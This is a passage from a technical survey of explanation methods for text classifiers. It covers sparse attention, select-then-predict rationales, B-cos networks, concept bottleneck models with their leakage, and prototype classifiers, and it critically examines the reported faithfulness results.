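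*Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers worry about attention when other methods for scoring words already exist. One answer is that those methods also fail in ways that depend on the model and the settings, as the planted tests showed. The same survey lists several attempts to repair attention instead, including by making it sparse.

### Softmax and sparsemax

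For raw scores z₁ to zₙ, the softmax weight of token i is

softmaxᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ

An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some weight. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that can give a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax returns the list of non-negative weights summing to one that is closest to the raw scores in squared distance. This amounts to subtracting a threshold τ (unrelated to Kendall's τ) from every score and setting negative results to zero:

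sparsemaxᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ)

To find the threshold, a program sorts the scores from highest to lowest and finds the largest k such that 1 + k × (the k-th score) is greater than the sum of the top k scores. The threshold is that sum minus 1, divided by k.

Suppose the attention layer gives the four words of "dull plot, wonderful acting" these raw scores:

| Word | Raw score | Softmax | Sparsemax |
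| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wonderful | 1.5 | 0.496 | 0.75 |
| dull | 1.0 | 0.301 | 0.25 |
| acting | 0.2 | 0.135 | 0 |
| plot | −0.5 | 0.067 | 0 |

For k = 2, 1 + 2 × 1.0 = 3 is greater than 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, so the condition holds. For k = 3, 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 is less than 2.7, so it fails. The threshold is therefore (2.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.75, and only two words have nonzero weight.

The number of zero weights depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. If all four scores double, "wonderful" gets a weight of 1 and "dull" drops to 0, whereas softmax would still give "dull" a weight of 0.25.

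Sparse attention gives some words a weight of zero, which is meant to show that the classifier did not use them, so that a reader can concentrate on the rest. Martins and Astudillo called the result more interpretable but did not test this claim. They compared accuracy on SNLI, a sentence-inference dataset, where sparsemax reached 82.2% and softmax 82.1%, and they printed four examples of selected words.

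If each hidden state and each raw score depend on a single word, as they can in the version without an LSTM, deleting a word whose score is below the sparsemax threshold would leave the output exactly the same. The word adds nothing to the sum, and it doesn't affect the other weights because sparsemax calculates the threshold only from the scores above it.

This argument fails at the first step for an LSTM or a transformer. In "not bad", the attention layer could give "not" a weight of zero and "bad" a weight of one. The hidden state at "bad" would still depend on "not", so deleting "not" could flip the label.

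### How much the hidden states mix

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention is easier to interpret, using an LSTM and a small two-layer transformer on IMDb, SST and a news dataset. They first used gradients to measure how strongly each input word affected each hidden state. They summarised these influences as an entropy between 0, where a single word has all the influence, and 1, where all words have equal influence.

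With sparsemax, the LSTM's average entropy was 0.72 on IMDb and 0.91 on SST. These values correspond to about 42 equally influential tokens in a 179-token review and about 15 in a 19-token sentence. Softmax gave nearly the same results for the LSTM (0.71 and 0.93). The transformer's hidden states mixed somewhat fewer words with sparsemax than with softmax, most clearly on SST, where the entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.63. An entropy of 0.63 still corresponds to about six equally influential words in an average sentence, so a single non-zero weight can reflect much of the sentence.

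Meister and colleagues also repeated the search for alternative attention weights. When they kept a trained LSTM classifier and changed only its attention, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76 on IMDb and from 0.82 to 0.76 on SST. When they trained a new classifier with different attention, accuracy did not fall. They infer that the new classifier probably redistributed information among its hidden states, which is consistent with the adversary's 2019 scores.

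### Does sparser attention track the words better?

The next comparison uses Kendall's τ again, now between the attention weights and two sets of gradient-based scores, one for the input words and one for the hidden states:

| Dataset and model | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb, LSTM | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
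| IMDb, transformer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| SST, LSTM | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SST, transformer | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention identified the LSTM's influential hidden states almost perfectly. This is partly true by construction, because a hidden state with a weight of zero also has a gradient of zero. Agreement for words fell in three of the four rows but rose sharply for the LSTM on SST. When words were scored by leave-one-out, no result on these two datasets changed by more than 0.06.

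Meister and colleagues also varied sparsity gradually, using a setting λ that adds a reward for concentrated weights. When λ is 0, the method is ordinary sparsemax. In the simplest form of the method, setting λ to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling all the raw scores, which leaves only "wonderful" in the example above. On IMDb, attention agreed less with word importance as λ rose. They conclude that sparsity may make attention less faithful.

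I think the way the measure handles ties weakens this conclusion. The measure is τ-b, a version of Kendall's τ for rankings with ties, and all words with zero weight are tied with each other. Suppose 13 of a review's 179 tokens have different non-zero weights and are also the 13 most important words, in exactly the right order. If the importance scores have no ties, τ-b is only 0.37. With fewer non-zero weights, the highest possible value is even lower. Some of the decline on IMDb could therefore occur even if attention had picked the right words every time. Comparing only the top few words would avoid this problem.

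Another of their results is unclear. They asked whether sparse attention concentrates importance on fewer input words, which would lower the entropy of the importance scores. They write that this entropy increases with sparsity. But they also define a larger λ as sparser and report strongly negative correlations between λ and the entropy, from −0.81 to −0.94 on the two sentiment datasets, which would mean that the entropy falls as attention becomes sparser. Until someone resolves this conflict, the result supports neither conclusion. Whichever direction is correct, the entropy stayed high in all the models, so they never found a small set of words that clearly accounted for the prediction.

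### Can a reader recover the label?

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reached a more favourable view of attention. They treat an explanation as a message of a few words that an explainer picks from the text and sends to a "layperson", here a simple bag-of-words classifier. The layperson tries to guess the original classifier's prediction from those words alone, and the success rate is the share of correct guesses.

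The original classifiers were recurrent networks with attention. The bag-of-words layperson saw five words per sentence for SST and ten per review for IMDb. In a separate test, two people guessed the labels of 200 IMDb reviews from five shuffled words each. These are the success rates in percent:

| Words chosen by | SST | IMDb | IMDb, human readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 69.4 | 67.3 | – |
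| Gradient × input | 79.4 | 86.3 | 73.5 |
| Softmax attention | 84.2 | 93.1 | 89.3 |
| Sparsemax attention | 85.2 | 93.3 | 89.0 |

Attention clearly beat gradient × input, but sparsity added almost nothing. The small gains are uncertain because the softmax and sparsemax rows are for explanations of two different classifiers, and Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only within one classifier. Sparsemax has a practical advantage because nobody has to decide how many words to show. It selected an average of 2.6 words per SST sentence and 12.9 per IMDb review. Its success rate was about the same as softmax's, and the classifier was as accurate.

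These results do not contradict the 2021 study, since the two experiments measured different things. A reader who sees "wonderful" will guess "positive" whether or not the classifier relied on that word. Treviso and Martins describe communication success as a criterion for plausibility. Their best explainer for human readers on IMDb was a separate network, trained jointly with the layperson to communicate the classifier's prediction. People guessed the prediction correctly 96.8% of the time from an average of 2.7 words. The network's training objective also included a term meant to tie it to the classifier's internal state, but the success rate does not show whether that term worked.

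### Sparse attention inside GPT-2

Recent work uses sparse attention to simplify the study of a model's internal steps. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a finished language model and train it further. In a transformer, each attention weight belongs to a query-key pair, which links the position that receives information (the query) to the position that supplies it (the key). Their method adds a gate to every pair:

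1. The model computes a probability that the gate is open.
2. It draws a 0 or a 1 with that probability and multiplies the ordinary softmax weight by the result.
3. Training reduces the expected number of open gates, but only as far as the model's prediction error stays near a target close to the original level.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention pairs, far fewer than one per position in an average head. The target error was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%.

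To see whether this made the model easier to analyse, Draye and colleagues traced how features inside GPT-2 influence each other through attention. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution between two features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from features related to "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Each analysis took minutes to compute instead of hours.

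These figures come from ten analyses of tasks such as completing a phrase or naming a number larger than an earlier one. None concerned sentiment or tested a list of word scores. The figures are evidence that the sparse model's internal routes are easier to trace, which helps with claims about mechanism. But the sparse model was retrained, so its routes may differ from those of the original GPT-2. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

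### Choosing which tokens get full processing

A network can also be sparse in the tokens it processes. *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (Arthanari, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents SEWN, a network built to save computing time. A small learned gate scores every token. In the sparse version, only the highest-scoring tokens enter a four-layer stream that does most of the processing, while all tokens enter a two-layer stream that needs less computation. The gate's scores also serve as an explanation.

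They tested the scores on 200 texts at a time by masking the top 20% of tokens, the bottom 20%, or a random 20%, and measuring how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. To pass, the top tokens had to cause a larger fall than random ones, and random ones a larger fall than the bottom ones. The comparison between learned and random selection used PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research:

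| Selection of tokens | Accuracy | Fall, top 20% masked | Fall, bottom 20% masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned gate | 82.7% | 0.328 | 0.006 |
| Random | 80.1% | 0.043 | 0.031 |

The learned gate passed, and random selection did not. Arthanari and colleagues conclude that the result comes from the learned ranking, not merely from keeping some tokens out of the main stream. Their control only partly supports this. The random version draws new tokens on each run, so after the tester masks the tokens from one run, the next run uses others. The paper doesn't test a random selection that stays fixed for each text, which might have passed because masking tokens in the main stream would probably matter more than masking the rest.

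The masking tests used PubMedQA, general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and a multiple-choice task (SWAG), but no sentiment data. The IMDb experiments measured only accuracy and speed. Sparse SEWN reached 87.0% accuracy and BERT 93.5%, but SEWN was at least five times as fast. It is still unknown whether SEWN's gate finds the words that determine a film review's label.

Ordinary attention in BERT's last layer also passed the test on PubMedQA, with a fall of 0.294 for the top tokens, so the test does not show that an explanation needs a sparse design. When Arthanari and colleagues built a non-sparse version of SEWN on RoBERTa instead of BERT, its gate failed the test on BoolQ, and they could not explain why.

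### What a zero guarantees

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, treat sparse attention and sparse weights as separate approaches to making networks interpretable. Together with the selection of words, this gives three places where a network can have zeros, and each supports a different claim:

| What is zero | What follows | What does not follow |
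| --- | --- | --- |
| An attention weight | This head takes nothing directly from that position in this layer | The word had no effect on the label |
| A word's admission to the predictor | The predictor cannot use the word, if it has no other source | The part that selects the words ignored it |
| A learned weight between two units | The two units have no direct connection, whatever the text | A particular word did not matter in this review |

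In a transformer, a word can still affect the output when one attention head gives its position zero weight. Another head may take information from the same position, or an earlier layer may already have copied the word's information to other positions. A zero weight shows that the word had no effect only if every other path from the word to the output is also blocked.

Keeping a word out of the predictor blocks these routes only if the selection happens before any information is mixed between words. SEWN doesn't meet this condition because rejected tokens still enter its low-compute stream, through which they can influence the label. Even with strict selection, an unselected word can determine which other words the predictor receives, as in the "Iran" example.

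Zeros among the learned weights are the same for every text, whereas the other two kinds of zero vary from text to text. In a bag-of-words classifier, a word with a learned weight of zero cannot affect the classification of any review, which is the strongest guarantee of the three. In a deep network, most learned weights connect internal units, not words to labels. Removing most of them can leave a circuit small enough to study, but a developer who wants to know why a review was classified as positive still has to run that review through the circuit and change its words.

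## Classifiers built to be explained

Researchers can build a classifier whose explanation is part of its computation, instead of explaining a finished one. Some designs pass only selected words to the part that assigns the label. Others turn the whole network into a weighted sum of its input tokens, or make the decision go through named concepts or example reviews. Each design shows one step of the decision exactly, but much of the computation may happen before that step.

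### Select first, then predict

A select-then-predict model has two networks, a selector and a predictor. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes them as players in a cooperative game:

1. The selector processes the whole review and computes probabilities for different masks. A mask is a list with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop.
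2. The program draws one mask and applies it to the review, which leaves the rationale.
3. The predictor receives only the rationale and outputs a probability for each label.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictor more accurate.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced this design in 2016. Gradients cannot pass through a hard choice between 0 and 1, so their selector learned by trial and error. HardKuma, a 2019 version, lets the selector output any number from 0 to 1, including exactly 0, and multiplies the word's embedding by that number.

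FRESH, which Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains its parts separately. An ordinary classifier first learns from full reviews. An attribution method then scores each word by its importance to this classifier's prediction, and a second classifier learns from the top-scored words alone.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls the advantage of these models "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor, which never receives those words, but not of the whole model, because a dropped word can still affect which words are selected, as "Iran" did when the selector passed "disappointed" to the predictor.

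### How the choice of words can carry the label

A selector can also encode the label in its choice of words. Choosing one word out of twenty can convey more than four bits, and a two-way label needs only one. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a selector that keeps a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other. The predictor can then be very accurate without receiving any opinion words.

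Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, build a similar case from an ordinary classifier. The classifier labels the full review, and the selector then passes the predictor the first word if the label is positive or the first two words if it is negative. The predictor can match the classifier's accuracy just by counting the words, but the rationale does not explain how the classifier reached its label.

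Nobody would accept such rationales, but a second version hides the same trick behind sensible-looking ones. The selector passes on the three most positive words when the ordinary classifier labels the text positive, and the three most negative when it labels the text negative. The classifier has still made the decision earlier and by unknown means. Zheng and colleagues add that a single network could learn to imitate the classifier and the selection rule together, which would leave no visible sign of the two steps.

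FRESH comes close to this second version by design. Its first classifier processes the full review, and its attribution method may score words by how strongly they support that classifier's predicted label. Training the parts separately prevents them from developing a shared code, but the selected words can still convey the first classifier's decision. HardKuma may also convey information through the number by which it multiplies each embedding, which an ordinary highlight does not show.

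The 2019 game-theoretic paper proposes a defence in which a second, adversarial selector is trained to produce rationales for a class from texts that do not belong to it. Every text contains commas, so the adversary can copy a code made of punctuation, and using one does not help the first selector. This should work against meaningless symbols. It would not obviously help in the "Iran" example, because "disappointed" is a genuine sign of a negative review and only the reason for choosing it is hidden.

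Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people can predict what trained selectors will do. They trained the 2016 design and HardKuma on the five-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". People judged that 91 of 100 checked replacements left the sentiment unchanged. When the predicted label stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 23% of cases for the 2016 design and 34% for HardKuma. With HardKuma, more than 70% of the changes in selection affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

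After seeing ten real examples, graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, when guessing would give about 40. The study was small, but its results suggest that people cannot work out the selection rule by looking at examples. An unstable rationale does not break the guarantee about which words reach the predictor, and a selector may switch harmlessly between equally useful words in a sentence.

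### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, compared both kinds of model with classifiers that use the full text. HardKuma used an LSTM and FRESH used BERT. The table gives average F1 scores over five training runs. For FRESH, the word scores are attention weights multiplied by their gradients, which worked best in most cases:

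| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM, full text | HardKuma | BERT, full text | FRESH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | SST | 81.7 | 77.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| SST | IMDb | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| SST | Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 87.4 | 82.0 | 91.1 | 87.9 |
| IMDb | SST | 77.5 | 73.6 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
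| Yelp | SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

On the kind of review they were trained on, FRESH lost two to three points and HardKuma lost four to five. These losses are small given how little text the predictors received. On IMDb, both models kept about 2% of the words, or about four words of a 200-word review.

Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that such models also perform comparably to full-text models outside their training domain. They found no significant difference for HardKuma in nine of twelve pairs of datasets, and for FRESH in five. Their conclusion overstates how well the models perform on film reviews. Six of the twelve pairs involve only Amazon product reviews, and with five runs per model, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. When tested on film reviews, the models trained on Yelp scored 8 to 28 points lower than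 full-text models. HardKuma beat the full-text LSTM when both were trained on IMDb and tested on Yelp, but both scored below the roughly 50 points expected from random guessing.

One cause may be that the selector favors vocabulary from the domain it was trained on. In the film review "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", a BERT model trained on Yelp gave the most importance to "behavior", while models trained on film reviews also highlighted "funny". If the selector drops "funny", the predictor cannot recover it.

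The choice of attribution method mattered more than the design. With integrated gradients instead of scaled attention, FRESH's score on IMDb fell from 87.9 to 59.7. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reliably predict which method would make a good selector, but each comparison covered only five methods, too few to detect a moderate link.

A score of 87.9 from four words could mean that four opinion words are usually enough to determine the sentiment of a review. It could also mean that the choice of words reveals the label the first classifier predicted from the full text. In the earlier test, people guessed labels from five shuffled words and were right about 89% of the time, which supports the first explanation. Neither result shows why the selector chose those words.

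### B-cos: a network without biases

B-cos models keep every word and try to make the entire calculation add up. A typical network can be written as

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

where x is the input, and the weights W(x) and the bias b(x) both depend on it. If b(x) were zero, each token's share of W(x)x would be its contribution, and the contributions would add up to the output. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, therefore remove every bias from a pre-trained model such as BERT. They also replace each ordinary linear unit with

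B-cos(x) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the unit's weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input's direction matches that of ŵ. Setting B to 1 gives an ordinary linear unit without a bias. A higher B weakens the response to inputs that point in other directions.

For example, let x = (3, 4) and B = 1.5. A unit with ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as x, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. A unit with ŵ = (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6, and its output falls from the plain dot product of 3 to 3 × √0.6 = 2.32. We can also write this output as (0.77, 0) · (3, 4), a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. Training with a higher B pushes the weights to line up with patterns that matter for the task.

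The other parts of the transformer take the same form:

1. An attention layer multiplies the input by its attention weights and by fixed matrices, so all of these count as part of W(x).
2. An activation function such as GELU multiplies its input by a number that depends on that input.
3. A connection that adds a layer's input to its output adds 1 to the relevant weights.
4. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix for the review.

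The contribution of token i to a label is then the dot product of its embedding with the matching part of that matrix. For every review, these contributions sum exactly to the label's score.

### What the exact sum leaves open

Adding up exactly is a weak property, because any function f can be written as an input-dependent weighted sum, for instance with the weights f(x) × x / ‖x‖² when x is not zero. B-cos improves on this by taking its weights from the network's own steps, but it still depends on a choice of which quantities count as weights and which as inputs.

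B-cos treats attention weights as part of W(x), so in the "not bad" example it gives the same scores as DecompX, −0.5 for "not" and +1.5 for "bad". Treating the content as the weight instead would give +3 for "not" and −2 for "bad". Both pairs of scores sum to 1, but they give each word opposite signs, and neither pair predicts the effect of deleting each word.

A B-cos score therefore correctly describes one way of breaking down the forward pass, but, like a DecompX score, it can miss a word's effect on attention.

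### B-cos results on IMDb

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary BERT and a B-cos BERT on IMDb and compared explanations of both. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averages over removing or keeping the top 10% to 90% of tokens, in percentage points. They also joined reviews of different classes, a variant of the hybrid-document test, and measured the share of positive scores that fell in the right review:

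| Classifier | Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Joined reviews (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BERT | Shapley sampling | 58.29 | 2.44 | 71.29 |
| Ordinary BERT | DecompX | 57.94 | 2.41 | 63.27 |
| Ordinary BERT | LIME | 51.45 | 6.07 | 60.15 |
| Ordinary BERT | Gradient × input | 18.29 | 16.96 | 49.42 |
| B-cos BERT | Shapley sampling | 35.95 | 0.66 | 52.14 |
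| B-cos BERT | LIME | 70.05 | −1.55 | 60.03 |
| B-cos BERT | Gradient × input | 61.74 | −2.39 | 52.95 |
| B-cos BERT | B-cos scores | 75.33 | −2.95 | 70.27 |

The B-cos scores did best on both deletion measures. On joined reviews, Shapley sampling on the ordinary model did slightly better, which contradicts the paper's statement that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful. The gap is only about one point, and with DistilBERT B-cos did better (71.95, against 70.27 for Shapley sampling). The Shapley estimates also used only 25 samples, so using more samples might improve them.

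Accuracy on IMDb fell from 94.06% to 89.85%, which means about 70% more errors. Twenty extra passes of training on Wikipedia before fine-tuning raised accuracy to 91.75% and the score on joined reviews to 76.66. On the other two datasets, news topics and hate speech, accuracy fell by only about one point.

B-cos explanations are fast to compute. Explaining 100 IMDb reviews took 0.08 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for Shapley sampling on the ordinary model.

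### Scores from two different models

The main comparison, 75.33 for B-cos against 58.29 for Shapley sampling, involves different models as well as different explanation methods. Deletion scores also depend on how each model handles damaged text, and this effect can be large. In the table, LIME's comprehensiveness was 18.6 points higher when it explained the B-cos model instead of the ordinary one, which is more than the 17-point lead of B-cos over Shapley sampling.

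An experiment on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, supports the same conclusion. Training B-cos BERT with the usual loss function instead of the one Wang and colleagues prefer barely changed accuracy (79.00% and 78.64%), but it lowered comprehensiveness by about ten points (from 59.66 to 49.22) and slightly raised the score on joined texts. The choice of loss function can thus raise one measure of faithfulness and lower another, even when the explanation method stays the same.

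Comparing explanations of the same model is safer. On B-cos BERT, the built-in scores beat LIME by 5.3 points on comprehensiveness and by 10.2 points on joined reviews. This is good evidence that the built-in scores explain that model better than LIME does, but it does not show how much easier a B-cos model is to explain than an ordinary one.

A developer choosing between the two classifiers needs to compare them. Using random scores would give each model its own baseline, and swapping names would avoid the need for masks. Neither test makes up for the lost accuracy.

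B-cos models may also rely more on spurious cues than ordinary models do. In HateXplain, 49% of test texts containing the word "black" had a positive label. The ordinary model predicted that label for 53% of them, B-cos BERT with B = 1.5 for 57%, and a version with B = 2.5 for 74%. Wang and colleagues argue that better explanations make such cues easier to find, but that would help only if a developer checks the explanations and then corrects the model.

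### Deciding by named concepts

Word scores show which words mattered, but the reader has to work out why. A concept bottleneck model instead first scores the text on named concepts, such as "overpriced" or "amazing flavors". A final layer, usually linear, then computes the label from those scores.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built such classifiers, called CB-LLMs, without asking people to label concepts:

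1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, 208 in total for SST-2 and 248 for Yelp reviews.
2. A separate model turns each concept and each review into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the review's score for that concept.
3. A correction step sets negative scores to zero, along with the scores of all concepts listed for the wrong class.
4. RoBERTa, with a layer that has one neuron per concept, learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
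5. A linear layer with few non-zero weights learns to predict the label from the neurons' positive activations.

A concept contributes its activation times its weight to a label's score, just as a word in a bag-of-words classifier contributes its count times its weight. The label's score is exactly the sum of these contributions plus a bias.

The CB-LLM was nearly as accurate as ordinary RoBERTa on SST-2 (94.07% versus 94.62%) and slightly more accurate on Yelp (98.06% versus 97.78%). Without the correction step, its accuracy was only 90.12% on SST-2 and 93.12% on Yelp.

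The correction explains the high accuracy, but it changes what the concepts mean. Suppose a positive review calls a restaurant overpriced but praises the food, and the review's raw scores are 0.6 for "overpriced" and 0.5 for "amazing flavors". Because the review is positive and "overpriced" is on the negative list, the corrected score for "overpriced" is 0. The neuron therefore learns to respond to overpricing only in reviews that are negative overall, although it is still named "overpriced".

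After the correction, only concepts for the true class have non-zero scores, so anyone could read off the label by checking which group is active, without knowing what the concepts mean. Sun and colleagues present the correction as a repair of inaccurate scores, and it may well remove some errors, but it also encodes the label in the values that the concept layer learns to reproduce.

### Do human ratings measure faithfulness?

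Sun and colleagues used ratings from paid online workers to evaluate what they call faithfulness. In the first task, workers saw a concept and the texts that most strongly activated its neuron, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the two matched. The comparison model was a version of two earlier concept bottlenecks that used Llama 3 to label concepts. On SST-2, the CB-LLM and the comparison model both scored 3.47. On Yelp, the CB-LLM scored 4.33 and the comparison model 2.67.

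This task tests whether a concept's name fits the texts, which a concept explanation needs, but not whether the neuron affected the label. It could also miss the problem with the correction step. A neuron for "overpriced, in a negative review" would be most active on negative reviews that complain about prices, so workers would rate its name as a good fit. They would have to see positive reviews with the same complaint to notice that the name omits the review's sentiment.

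In the second task, which measured plausibility, workers compared explanations from the two models and chose the better one. About half the answers favoured the CB-LLM.

Removing a concept provides better evidence. When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced" in the Yelp classifier, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of them (79%) described something as overpriced. The concept therefore affected the label, mostly in reviews where its name applied. The 79% figure would be more informative alongside the share for all negative reviews, many of which may also complain about prices.

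### Leakage through concept scores

A concept layer leaks when it passes on information about the class label that the concept labels do not contain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict the class "male".

Fractional concept scores can easily carry information about sentiment beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose two reviews both mention the acting. The concept "mentions the acting" should apply equally to both, but the network could output 0.9 for the positive review and 0.6 for the negative one. A reader would take both scores as "yes", but the final layer could use the difference to tell the reviews apart.

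How much the final layer can exploit such differences depends on training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three approaches:

- **Independent:** the final layer learns from the true concept labels, so it never sees the fractional scores during training.
- **Sequential:** the concept network learns first, and the final layer then learns from its scores.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, so errors in the final label also change the concept scores.

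Researchers found leakage first in jointly trained models and later in sequentially trained ones. CB-LLM's final layer learns from the concept network's outputs, as in sequential training.

High accuracy on the concepts does not rule out leakage. One test from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* takes the concepts whose true labels correlate least with the target and trains two simple classifiers on them, one using the true labels and the other using the model's scores. If the true label of "mentions the acting" does not predict sentiment but the model's score for it predicts sentiment well, information about sentiment has leaked into the score.

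*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more drastic test on images. It gives every training example another example's concept labels and retrains the model. The concepts are now meaningless, so the accuracy of a model that decides by their meaning should fall to chance, which is 10% with ten classes. Any accuracy above chance is leakage. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, chance would be 50%.

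Similarly, suppose someone shuffled CB-LLM's raw concept scores among reviews before the correction step. The correction would still set the score of every concept listed for the wrong class to zero, so the label could be inferred from the remaining scores even though they came from other reviews.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) finds that stronger supervision on concept labels does not generally prevent leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete. Some models add a separate channel for the missing information, but they may rely on it so heavily that they bypass the concepts.

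*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is desirable. In practice, lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to them misses some information in the input that helps predict the label. The paper proposes encouraging "benign leakage", which adds the missing information without harming the other properties people want from concepts.

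Letting a classifier use information beyond its named concepts is a reasonable way to protect accuracy. In sentiment classification, for example, no list of 208 concepts covers every way to praise or criticise a film. But if the score for "mentions the acting" also encodes this extra information, the explanation wrongly attributes its effect to the acting. Putting the extra information in a separate channel at least shows how much of the decision the named concepts do not cover.

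### Deciding by similar reviews

Prototype classifiers explain a label by pointing to examples. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that turns a review into a vector using BERT or another pre-trained model, then measures its similarity to learned vectors called prototypes, each of which belongs to a class. The classifier multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training repeatedly moves each prototype to the nearest training sentence of its class, so readers can see which real sentence it stands for.

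One test sentence from a Rotten Tomatoes film review called the film "insufferable" and said it would put the viewer to sleep. The most important prototype was a review that began "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted". A reader can understand this explanation, and the similarity did enter the calculation, but the explanation does not show why the two vectors were similar. BERT could have placed them close together because both sentences are negative, because both describe boredom, or for some reason a reader would never guess.

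Fanconi and colleagues try to fill this gap by highlighting words. They remove up to ten words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose loss reduces the similarity most, and then show the smallest group that accounts for 75% of the total change. The highlights therefore come from a deletion method applied afterwards, not from the classifier's design.

They compared the BERT version with the 2016 select-then-predict model:

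| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Select-then-predict (2016 design) | 19.12 | 5.81 | 73.84% |
| Prototypes with BERT | 52.90 | 2.63 | 82.65% |

The prototype model did better in every column, but it had the advantages of using a pre-trained encoder and choosing its highlights by deleting words, which is also how the test works. The older model's low comprehensiveness is compatible with its guarantee, because when the tester deletes the rationale, the selector can pick other words from the rest of the review, and these may support the same label.

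Adding learned weights for the vector dimensions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.46% to 82.14% in a separate set of five runs. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier is less accurate than the best ordinary ones and that its encoder remains a black box.

### Steerling-8B: concepts in a general language model

Steerling-8B is a text-generating model that uses concepts and trained masks. Madsen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 1.35 trillion tokens. An automated system labelled short passages of the training text using a set of more than 33,000 named concepts. The model also learned about three times as many unnamed concepts.

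Just before the output layer, the model splits its final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the vectors for named concepts, u is the same for unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of any output token y splits in the same way:

score of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y holds the output layer's weights for y. The first two terms can be divided further into one contribution per concept. If someone used the model as a sentiment classifier, subtracting the contributions for "negative" from those for "positive" would show how much each concept added to the log-odds.

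Steerling-8B's training also masks varying shares of the text, so masked inputs resemble its training data, as they do for a model after masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues also use the mask's embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients. Training includes masks and real tokens but not the mixtures of the two that integrated gradients requires, so their claim that the model was trained on the states along the path is too strong.

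The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The evaluation during pretraining covered five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with further checks on mathematics, code and steering, but it did not include sentiment classification. The results therefore cannot show whether the model's concept contributions faithfully explain labels on SST-2 or IMDb.

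### An exact decomposition can still be hard to understand

Steerling-8B's vector h always equals the sum of its three parts, k, u and ε, because ε is defined as h minus the other two. The sum would be exact even if k and u were random. Splitting h into its coordinates is also exact, but the coordinates can't be read as reasons. The decomposition's value depends on training, which pushes the model to put useful information into the concepts and keep the remainder ε small.

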